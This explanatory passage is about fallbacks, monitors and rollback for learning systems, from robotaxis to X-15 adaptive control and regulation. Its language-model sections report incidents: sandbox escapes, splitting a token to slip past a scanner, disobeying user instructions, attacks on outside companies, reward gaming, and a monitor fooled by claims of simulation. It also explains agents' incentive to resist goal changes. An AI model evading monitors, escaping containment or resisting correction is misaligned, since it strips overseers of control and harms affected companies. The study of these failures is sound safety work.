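The accounts differ on the cause. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Either problem would have affected many cars at once.

Each stop may have been the right choice for that car. But the availability formula treats stops as separate events, and a power cut can trigger hundreds together. The stopped cars also compete for the same help. Waymo told the city that about 70 people assist its worldwide fleet at any time. Suppose 800 cars depend on 70 assistants and each request takes one minute, so the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. If each car asks after every five minutes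 of driving, the assistants can keep only 350 cars moving, and the other 450 stand still.

Simultaneous stops become a hazard when they block routes that other people urgently need. If an ambulance passes 20 junctions and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being blocked, it has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting a blocked one. If the chance at each junction is 5 per cent, the overall chance is about 64 per cent. Engineers therefore have to analyse the fail-safe state for the whole fleet, including how quickly they can clear stopped cars when the network or the remote staff fail. Annual availability does not reveal this problem, because a day without service lowers it by only about 0.3 percentage points. Koopman told the Cyprus Mail that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

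### Pressure to loosen the fallback

Operators have a strong incentive to loosen or disable a fallback that triggers too often. If a monitor raises 3.6 false alarms an hour and a real hazard arises once every 1,000 hours, staff see about 3,600 needless switches for each useful one. Loosening the monitor's threshold improves service the same day, but an accident that results may not happen for years.

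Designers feel this pressure too. Nesti and colleagues, for example, chose small side zones for their rover to avoid false stops. After the power cut, Waymo called its confirmation rule a precaution from its early deployment and said it was changing the software to make cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change may be justified, since the cars had crossed thousands of such junctions. But even if no crossing went wrong, 7,000 crossings show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 2,300, and remote staff may have confirmed some of them.

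Withdrawing a service can also harm people who depend on it, which gives operators a better argument than convenience for keeping it running. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, some residents wanted them off the streets during large events. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith accepts this as a short-term solution in some cases, but not a permanent one. He gives the examples of a janitor who has to get home at night and an emergency room technician who has to reach the hospital.

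### Lowering the cost while keeping the protection

A graded fallback reduces the pressure by giving up less function. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) slows a robot arm along its planned path when a person comes near. In real-world tests, the robot completed about 80 per cent of its tasks with or without the filter. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared holding still with retreating. In one test, holding still reduced task success by 21.4 percentage points, while retreating reduced it by 5.2. In another, retreating reduced the hazard rate but holding still did not.

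Engineers can also reduce false alarms, for example by requiring two alarms in a row before the fallback takes over. If the checks were independent, false alarms would drop from one every 2.8 hours to one about every 32 years. In practice, they may not be independent, because the same glare can cause both alarms. Waiting for the second check also delays the fallback by 0.1 seconds, so under the earlier switching rule a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 18.6 m of clear road instead of 16.8 m.

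A more accurate recoverable set avoids unnecessary switches without this delay. With the method in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, compared with at least 12.45 seconds in Jäger's design. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path. These figures come from only a few runs.

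The remaining safeguard is preventing operators from changing thresholds alone. Designers can store the thresholds where the operator's software cannot alter them, and require an independent safety team or a regulator to approve changes, because an operator may judge its own risks too favourably. In its filing, Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's proceeding to address, while the SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet. A regulator can also narrow the operating domain without stopping the whole service. In November 2026, California's vehicle regulator ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

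Outside approval takes time, which is dangerous when a threshold is too loose. An operator who discovers worn brakes should be able to tighten the threshold at once and need approval only to loosen it again. But if every car in a fleet becomes more cautious at the same junctions, the cars may block more ambulances, so a regulator may need to review stricter settings as well.

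## Applying the strategy to language models and agents

Language models also change after people start using them, and companies now pause, restrict and roll back their models in ways that resemble safe reconfiguration. The risk is greatest with an *agent*, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its configuration consists of the model's weights, its written instructions, the notes it has stored about earlier cases, its tools, and its permissions, such as issuing refunds of up to 50 euros.

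An update can alter any of these. Qi and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop that ends with a learning step, in which the agent may revise its memory and search indexes as well as the model. An agent can therefore be a learning system even if its weights never change. For example, if the refund agent saves a note in its memory that customers who mention a lawyer should always get their money back, it will treat later customers who mention one differently.

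| Part | Example of an update | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on last month's cases | The earlier model |
| Instructions | The agent rewrites its own list of rules | The last approved list |
| Memory | The agent stores the note about lawyers | No stored notes |
| Tools | The agent writes a program that pays refunds in batches | Only tools that people have reviewed |
| Permissions | The limit rises to 500 euros after a month without complaints | A lower limit, or permission only to read |

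The last resort is to stop the service entirely. This is usually an acceptable fail-safe state for a chatbot, which can stop in the middle of a sentence without hurting anyone. But an agent that stops halfway through moving the shop's customer records may leave some of them in neither the old location nor the new one. Like the robot in the middle of the road, it may have to finish what it is doing before it stops.

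The earlier methods work well for the refund limit. If the shop's payment software enforces the limit and the agent cannot change that software, the limit holds whatever the model learns, like the water heater's cut-off. The methods are harder to apply to the model's weights. The inductive argument starts from a configuration that engineers have shown to be safe, and nobody yet knows how to show this for a large language model under all the conditions it will meet. Developers have only test results, which are not enough to establish that starting point.

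### No formula for the recoverable set

Engineers could calculate when a vehicle's fallback had to take over because the state consisted of a speed and a distance, and they knew how the brakes would change both. An agent's state includes files, bank accounts, messages that people have already read and computers that belong to other companies. No equations predict how all this will change, so engineers can't apply a Lyapunov function or reachability analysis. The fallback is also weaker than a vehicle's brakes, because an earlier model can stop adding to the damage but doesn't undo the damage already done.

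The nearest substitute is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that developers can delete. As long as the agent's effects stay inside the sandbox, deleting it undoes them all. The recoverable set is therefore all states in which nothing has left the sandbox. This boundary is crude, but people can understand and test it, and it holds for any model that cannot break out.

Outside a sandbox, safety depends heavily on how quickly the monitor works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes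 that it is a false alarm. An agent that runs a command every 10 seconds could run 360 commands in the hour covered by these two periods. Under the switching rule for Simplex, the agent could keep control only if the situation would still be recoverable after the worst 360 commands it could give.

A monitor that checks each action beforehand avoids this delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be breaking out, then ends the task and alerts a person. Maderbacher's monitor also checks proposed commands, but it calculates whether the next state is recoverable, while the classifier estimates whether the action is dangerous.

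### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI rolled it back later that month.

OpenAI published an account a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The automated test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. One new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User approval is a poor check on a model trained partly on user approval. Schweisthal and colleagues kept their acceptance test separate from the learning score for the same reason.

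By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The flattering version had been in general use for about three days before this full rollback began, and the rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

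### Pausing and restricting models in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which only some employees could use. In one test, users told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal chat service. The model instead followed the task's public instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results there.

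In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two pieces, which the scanner did not recognise, and rejoined them later. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

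OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then restored limited access. In the strategy's terms, the system moved to a stopped state and returned in a more restricted configuration.

The evidence for restoring access was thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It gave no counts, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier mistake. One of the low-severity actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious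 circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It had set the safeguards cautiously at first and was adjusting them to interrupt less often, so it faced the familiar temptation to loosen a monitor.

The August pauses followed a more serious failure in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on any task that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then let tasks resume one by one as it made them secure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. Fortune (2026) reported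 that OpenAI had deactivated one of the two models that took part in the attack.

These measures took extra time and computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September in several configurations. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking skills, while accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refused more requests. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action. When a program calls the model directly, no user is there to review it, so the task stops. A permission may therefore need different fallbacks depending on whether a person is present.

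OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of its own agents then tried to break out of the research environment. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted later that month, explains that models in training need this containment because they may not have completed their safety training.

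OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a review earlier in the year, two outside safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

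OpenAI also rejected a finished candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI kept the older model in service and hoped to train the same base model further. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release to outsiders.

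### Rolling back during training

Anthropic rolled back a model before it reached any users. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks because the model would otherwise have learned the same habits again.

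This is close to an ideal rollback. A saved copy of the weights is exact, so if the model has affected nothing outside its training environment, restoring the copy loses nothing that matters except three days of computing.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and put those tasks back only after repairing them. After incidents it disclosed in July, it paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed justified warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer.

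However, an earlier version is not always safer. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. If Astra developed a different fault, returning to Sol might remove it but bring back this behaviour. Verified controllers make good fallbacks because they are simple, but an earlier language model is about as complicated as its successor, and nobody has verified it either. Reducing the model's permissions or suspending the service may be better than returning to an earlier version.

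### Requiring documentation before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but doubts that the argument can be as rigorous as in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The proposal covers technical safeguards, working procedures and the investigation of incidents.

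The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents:

- Developers check the training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit faults in a task.
- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Developers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
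- Saved versions of the model try to break out of the sandbox, after an analysis of whether the attempt is safe.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run that goes wrong.
- Developers store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter later.

The proposal would require a documented argument before each stage of learning, as Hauge and Stølen did for an adaptive controller. But it applies only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. The refund agent's note about lawyers would not need such an argument, even if it changed the agent's decisions more than another day of training would.

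### Agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides evidence of the danger from memory and tools. It examined agents that improve themselves by retraining their models, storing experience, writing tools or reorganising their own workflow. Safety could decline along all four routes, even when the agent used one of the best models of the time. Some agents became less cautious as they accumulated memories of past tasks. Others introduced security holes through tools they had written or reused. None of this required an attacker or a change in the goal. For instance, a refund agent that remembers which decisions earned good ratings may gradually learn to approve every request.

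Anthropic tested what faulty training can do to a model's weights. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated, then tested it in simulations where another model made up the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the hacking simulations. The comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, though Anthropic chose the environments for their faults, and an ordinary training run would contain far fewer faulty environments.

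Removing a permission from an agent is dependable only if software outside the agent enforces the removal and the agent can find no way round it. Gordon proved that deleting an action from a plan cannot break a "never" rule, but her proof assumes that the plan contains everything the agent can do. A language model that has lost one tool may look for another way to reach the same result, as OpenAI's long-running model did when the scanner stopped it.

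### A learner with a stake in its own updates

The parcel robot's steering network doesn't plan for its own future, but an agent that plans ahead to reach a goal might work out that it will achieve less of that goal if people change it. It then has a reason to delay the change, influence the people who decide on it, or damage the mechanism for making it. The agent could do this without fearing change, because a plan that includes interfering scores higher. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

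Monitoring can create a similar incentive during training. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, it can earn more by avoiding detection. When Anthropic built the monitor for its training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding evasion.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed an agent with no such reason to resist or seek a change of goal. People can upload a new *payload reward function*, which scores what the agent does, through a special terminal. The agent itself maximises a *container reward function* that never changes. At each step, the container pays

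i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i.

Here i is the current payload function, p is the one from the step before, and x and x′ describe the rest of the world before and after the step. V_p is the total reward that a perfect agent could expect from then on if p stayed in force forever, and V_i is the same for i. If nobody uploads anything, i and p are equal and the last two terms cancel. If somebody does, these terms add to the agent's reward exactly what it loses through the change, or subtract exactly what it gains.

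Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying people to delay a change of goal. At first, a petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. Later, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a function that gives −2 points for each petrol car.

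Suppose ten steps remain, and ignore the discount that Holtman applies to later rewards. The agent can earn 200 points from petrol cars without the change, but only 100 from electric cars after it. An ordinary agent therefore gains 10 points for each step it delays the change, and loses only 2 for each step it spends lobbying. It will lobby whenever a step of lobbying delays the change by more than a fifth of a step. In Holtman's simulation, an ordinary agent with enough influence prevented the change altogether.

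With the extra terms, if the change comes now, the agent receives 200 − 100 = 100 points in compensation and earns 100 from electric cars, for a total of 200. If the change comes one step later, it earns 20 points from petrol cars, then receives 180 − 90 = 90 in compensation and earns 90 from electric cars, again totalling 200. Since the agent gains nothing from the delay, lobbying would just lose it 2 points. In the simulation, this agent never lobbied, however much influence it had.

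Holtman proves that the agent always chooses the action that would be best if its present payload function were never going to change, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Both proofs assume that the terminal correctly reports the previous function along with the current one. The second proof also assumes that the terminal is isolated from the rest of the world, in a sense that Holtman defines mathematically and finds hard to put into words. He says the design suppresses the incentive to manipulate people, but not always fully.

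Indifference causes its own problems. Because the agent plans as if its goal were permanent, the petrol-car factory might scrap its machines for making electric cars the day before people change their minds. The agent also has no special reason to protect the terminal, and might take it apart for spare parts or build helpers that have no terminal. If people upload a harmful goal, the agent will pursue it. Holtman presents the design as one safety layer among several, and warns that people may not survive discovering some mistakes in a goal.

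The proofs are hard to apply to today's language models. Training shapes a model's behaviour through its weights, and its owners have no separate reward function to swap while it runs. Nobody can calculate V for the refund agent, let alone for one that works for weeks on the open internet. Holtman also describes a learning agent that would have the layer from the moment it is switched on, but the agent's predictions could still be wrong. The design is more useful as a precise statement of what a developer should want, which is an agent that gains nothing by influencing its own updates.

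### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Restriction and rollback still limit the harm, much as a staged release does. OpenAI found faults in its long-running model while only some of its employees were using it, and could stop the model immediately.

OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, which contained a better way to train a small language model, but it could not take back the information because other participants had already seen it. At least six later record entries cited the submission, and an agent from another company built on it. This information was useful, but a password or a customer's medical file would have spread just as easily.

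Anthropic's models did more harm in tests of their hacking skills. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which the models attacked real systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Removing the package prevents new installations and changing passwords stops further access, but neither reverses the exposure of data that has already been read.

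Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests for it, and in a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this as true. The rover's monitor had the same weakness when it relied on the network's laser.

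A company also cannot react to something it has not noticed. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause its long-running model, but compared repeated patching of the latest fault to "sitting on a time bomb". Each repair deals with a failure that people have seen, and the next failure may be worse. His objection matters most for agents with broad access, whose unforeseen actions can do lasting damage, and less for agents in a sandbox they cannot escape.

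The shop can make more of the refund agent's actions reversible. If its monitor needs one hour to react, the shop could hold outgoing payments for two. It could also move deleted records to an archive and have a person approve anything that permanently leaves the company. But some agents have to act immediately. An agent that defends a network during an attack may have to shut down a hospital's server within seconds, so its owners have to decide beforehand which servers it can reach.

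## Making the safety case and meeting regulators' requirements

Developers seldom decide alone whether a learning system is safe enough to use. A regulator or customer usually wants to see a safety case, which sets out the developers' argument that it is. Because a learning system changes its behaviour, that argument has to cover versions of the system that do not exist yet.

### A tree of claims

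A safety case starts from one main claim, for instance that the parcel robots are acceptably safe on the city's pavements, including while they learn. This claim depends on six others:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have identified the hazards | Hazard analysis for each situation, accident records, outside review | A near miss of a kind that is not on the list |
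| The fallback is safe | A calculated recoverable set, regular brake tests | A robot that needs more than the calculated distance to stop |
| Every permitted configuration is safe | One proof for the whole permitted range, or test results for each candidate | A permitted setting that causes a hazard within the operating domain |
| Every change is safe | Proven time limits for each step, rehearsed rollbacks | A changeover that overruns its limit or leaves two parts on different versions |
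| The monitor is reliable and independent | Tests with deliberate faults, a search for shared sensors, power and software | A danger that the monitor missed, or one fault that disables both monitor and controller |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A calculated accident rate, operating records, the agreement of those who bear the risk | A measured rate above the agreed limit |

All six have to hold, so if the developers have a 5 per cent doubt about each, their doubt about the main claim could be as high as 30 per cent.

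Each claim breaks down into smaller claims. For the fallback, the developers have to show that a robot can stop from every state in the recoverable set, that standing still is safe wherever it may stop, and that nothing it learns can weaken its brakes. They should also decide beforehand what the robots will do if a claim no longer holds. For example, a robot that fails its morning brake test stays parked.

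Suppose the city accepts at most one serious accident in a million trips. The learned controller gets a robot into danger once in 10,000 trips. The monitor misses one danger in 1,000, and the fallback fails one time in 2,000, so together these failures cause 1.5 accidents per 10 million trips. Each robot also changes its configuration once in 100 trips, and one change in 100,000 causes an accident, which adds one more accident per 10 million trips. The total is 2.5 accidents per 10 million trips, a quarter of the limit.

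Then an engineer notices that the monitor and the controller use the same camera, and tests show that the monitor actually misses one danger in 20. The estimated total rises to about 51 accidents in 10 million trips, five times the limit. Nobody has been hurt yet, but the claim about the monitor no longer holds, and neither does the claim about remaining risk, which depended on it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, also asks why a fallback that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. The usual answer is that the fallback does less. There was no good answer for the path-following robot in Jäger's simulation, because its fallback alone was almost as fast as the complete system.

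### The X-15 crash

Aviation has been wary of adaptive control partly because of one accident. The X-15 was an American rocket plane, launched from a bomber, that could reach the edge of space. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. That aircraft broke up in the air on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident in which crew died on a vehicle with such a system.

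The MH-96 flight controller adjusted its own gains in flight. At high altitude the air is thin and the control surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs large gains. In denser air, the same gains make it overcorrect. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) explains that the MH-96 slowly raised its gains until they reached a maximum or it detected the first signs of oscillation. Pilots liked the system, but it was designed to operate at the edge of instability.

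Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

1. One minute after the launch, the motor of a scientific experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
2. Adams reported that warning lights for the flight computer and instruments had come on. Ground control acknowledged this but kept telling him that the flight looked good.
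3. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams switched to a separate manual control for the small steering rockets, and about a minute later he reported a spin.
4. The aircraft came out of the spin into a steep, inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go.
5. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up.

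The electrical disturbance started the accident, and the adaptive system caused the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

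Several claims in the tree would have failed here. The hazard list left out the experiment's wiring, the permitted gains included unstable ones, and the change to manual control relied on an overloaded pilot to remember a switch.

Engineers now understand adaptive control much better. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the circumstances of the crash in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96. They then used later theory to develop an adaptive design that they describe as provably correct. Proving the controller stable, however, would still have left the wiring fault in place and the pilot without a warning.

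### Rushby's protective envelope

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, attributes the crash to adaptive control alone. This oversimplifies the cause, but his other reasons for caution do not depend on that explanation. Rushby explains that engineers certify an ordinary flight controller by proving its properties on a model of the aircraft. They show that it tolerates small errors in the model, check that the software does exactly what its specification requires, and confirm the result in flight tests.

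An adaptive controller causes three difficulties. Two components share the control task and can interfere with each other. The controller learns part of its model in flight, so engineers cannot verify the controller's stability against that model beforehand. The software is also no longer the deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm expected under the certification guidelines. Rushby thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two difficulties, but he offers no such remedy for the third.

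Rushby's solution is to use the Simplex architecture. The certified fallback defines a protective envelope and the monitor keeps the system within it, so the adaptive controller inside needs no certification of its own. Rushby says that engineers know, more or less, how to certify such a system and analyse its reliability.

Using an adaptive controller for performance and other controllers only for safety could also save money. An aircraft flies differently when it is low, slow and heavy than when it is high, fast and light, so conventional controllers often switch among as many as 30 sets of gains. Engineers have to certify every set and the transitions between them. Controllers that only have to be safe could manage with far fewer sets, which would leave less to certify.

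Rushby is much more doubtful about damaged aircraft, which enthusiasts often cite as the reason for adaptation. Any certificate would need assumptions about the damage, and he finds it almost impossible to state useful ones. For example, a piece of a wing flap may have come off cleanly, or it may still be attached and flapping. One proposal is to fly with a conventional controller and switch to an adaptive one after damage. He considers an automatic switch "impossible to certify" and believes pilots would never use a manual one.

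Simplex also switches automatically, but it switches to a controller that engineers have verified, so an unnecessary switch only reduces performance somewhat. The switch after damage would be from the verified controller to one that nobody can verify for the damaged aircraft. A false damage signal could then leave the unverified controller flying a healthy aircraft.

Rushby suggests that the guardrail could be turned off as a last resort, though this again raises the question of who or what would turn it off. RSimplex avoids switching to an unverified controller, but it depends on the kind of assumptions about damage that Rushby doubts engineers can state. Supporters of adaptive control often cite two accidents, one in which a DC-10 lost its hydraulics and one in which a Boeing 737's rudder jammed. In both cases, Rushby would have preferred a better aeroplane to adaptive control.

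He also mentions a way to verify the adaptive controller itself. Engineers prove that the conventional part stays stable if the adaptation is small, and that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. To avoid a circular argument, they must also show that both conditions hold at the start and that neither can be the first to fail. Even then, the software would not comply with the existing standard.

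### Where the software standard stops fitting

The DO-178 standard defines how developers show that aircraft software meets its requirements. A study by Wilkinson and colleagues compares the older version, DO-178B, with the newer DO-178C, using an adaptive flight controller as an example. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

The DO-178 process verifies code against requirements that are assumed to be correct and complete. For a learning controller, most of the difficulty lies in writing requirements that cover all the behaviour it may learn. Developers normally measure how much of a program's structure their tests have exercised, but tests could run every line of the learning software while trying only a handful of the values it might learn. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a similar measure for learned values, and a way to sort those values into a few classes whose members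 behave alike, but they knew of no technique for either.

They therefore want engineers to establish safety at the level of the whole system before the software process begins. They propose five objectives:

| Objective | Ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Design the adaptive algorithm to be stable and to settle on a solution | Mathematical proof, stated assumptions, a maximum time for settling |
| Keep it stable and settled during operation | Limits on inputs and learned values, a monitor with recovery logic |
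| Let it control only when appropriate | Explicit conditions for engaging and disengaging it |
| Prevent dangerous jumps when it engages or disengages | A gradual fade between controllers, learning that starts before the adaptive controller takes over |
| Stop it from learning from noise or drifting away from a good solution | Learning only when the measurements contain enough useful information |

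The last objective deals with learning from noise, a problem that limits alone do not solve. On a long, steady flight, the aircraft hardly moves and its sensors report mostly noise, so a controller that keeps learning may gradually lose good settings. One remedy is a *dead band*, a range of small signals that the learning algorithm ignores. If the noise stays within half a degree, for example, the controller might learn only from movements of more than one degree. However, it then also learns nothing from real changes too small to leave the band.

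The third objective would have applied directly to the X-15, where the adaptive system stayed engaged after the pilot had taken manual control.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommended three steps for certification: a structured safety case, system design that turns it into safety requirements, and software assurance under the latest standards. They wanted engineers to rely more on mathematical analysis and simulation and less on testing, and believed this would fit within the existing regulations without major change. But their study does not show that the plan works. They did not finish their comparison with DO-178, found that some of the necessary tools did not exist, and recommended a trial on a real adaptive system.

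### Current rules for aircraft

The FAA now distinguishes *learned AI* from *learning AI*. Learned AI finishes learning before it goes into service. Its developer may collect data in operation and train an improved version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Learning AI continues to change in operation. The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

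There is no accepted method for making the safety case for a system that keeps learning in use. The FAA gives such "learning AI" a lower priority than "learned AI", which is fixed after training, and in 2024 it expected research on learning AI to remain at an early stage for more than three years. It also thinks learning AI may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or repeated certification, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues had hoped the existing ones would be enough. For now, then, the practical route is to update an aircraft's AI between approvals. The FAA wants developers to gain experience first with less critical functions, small drones and experimental aircraft.

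The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation. The European Union is further along in writing rules. On 10 November 2025, its aviation safety agency, EASA, published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, including assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and two methods of training from data, supervised and unsupervised learning.

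In June 2026, EASA followed this with a draft of its wider technical guidance, which it says adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself allow an aircraft to learn in flight, since developers can train a controller this way in a simulator and then freeze it. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the November proposal closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

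EASA (2026) told other aviation authorities in September that it wants evidence on how developers control changes and detect declining performance after deployment. It did not describe a route for approving systems that learn in service, so developers in Europe should also plan on updates between approvals, at least until the final rules provide an alternative.

### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

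Medical device regulators allow more adaptation. The FDA cleared the insulin pump's adaptation to its wearer as part of the pump's function, so no one has to approve each new dose. The manufacturer may need a new submission to change the learning algorithm itself. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

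The FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI software in December 2024, expects a plan to contain three parts:

- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

A medical device may learn in service, but only within the limits of a change plan that the FDA has reviewed. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The device has to keep its intended use, and a change that fails its acceptance criteria does not go ahead under the plan.

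The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. When a system continues to learn in service, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

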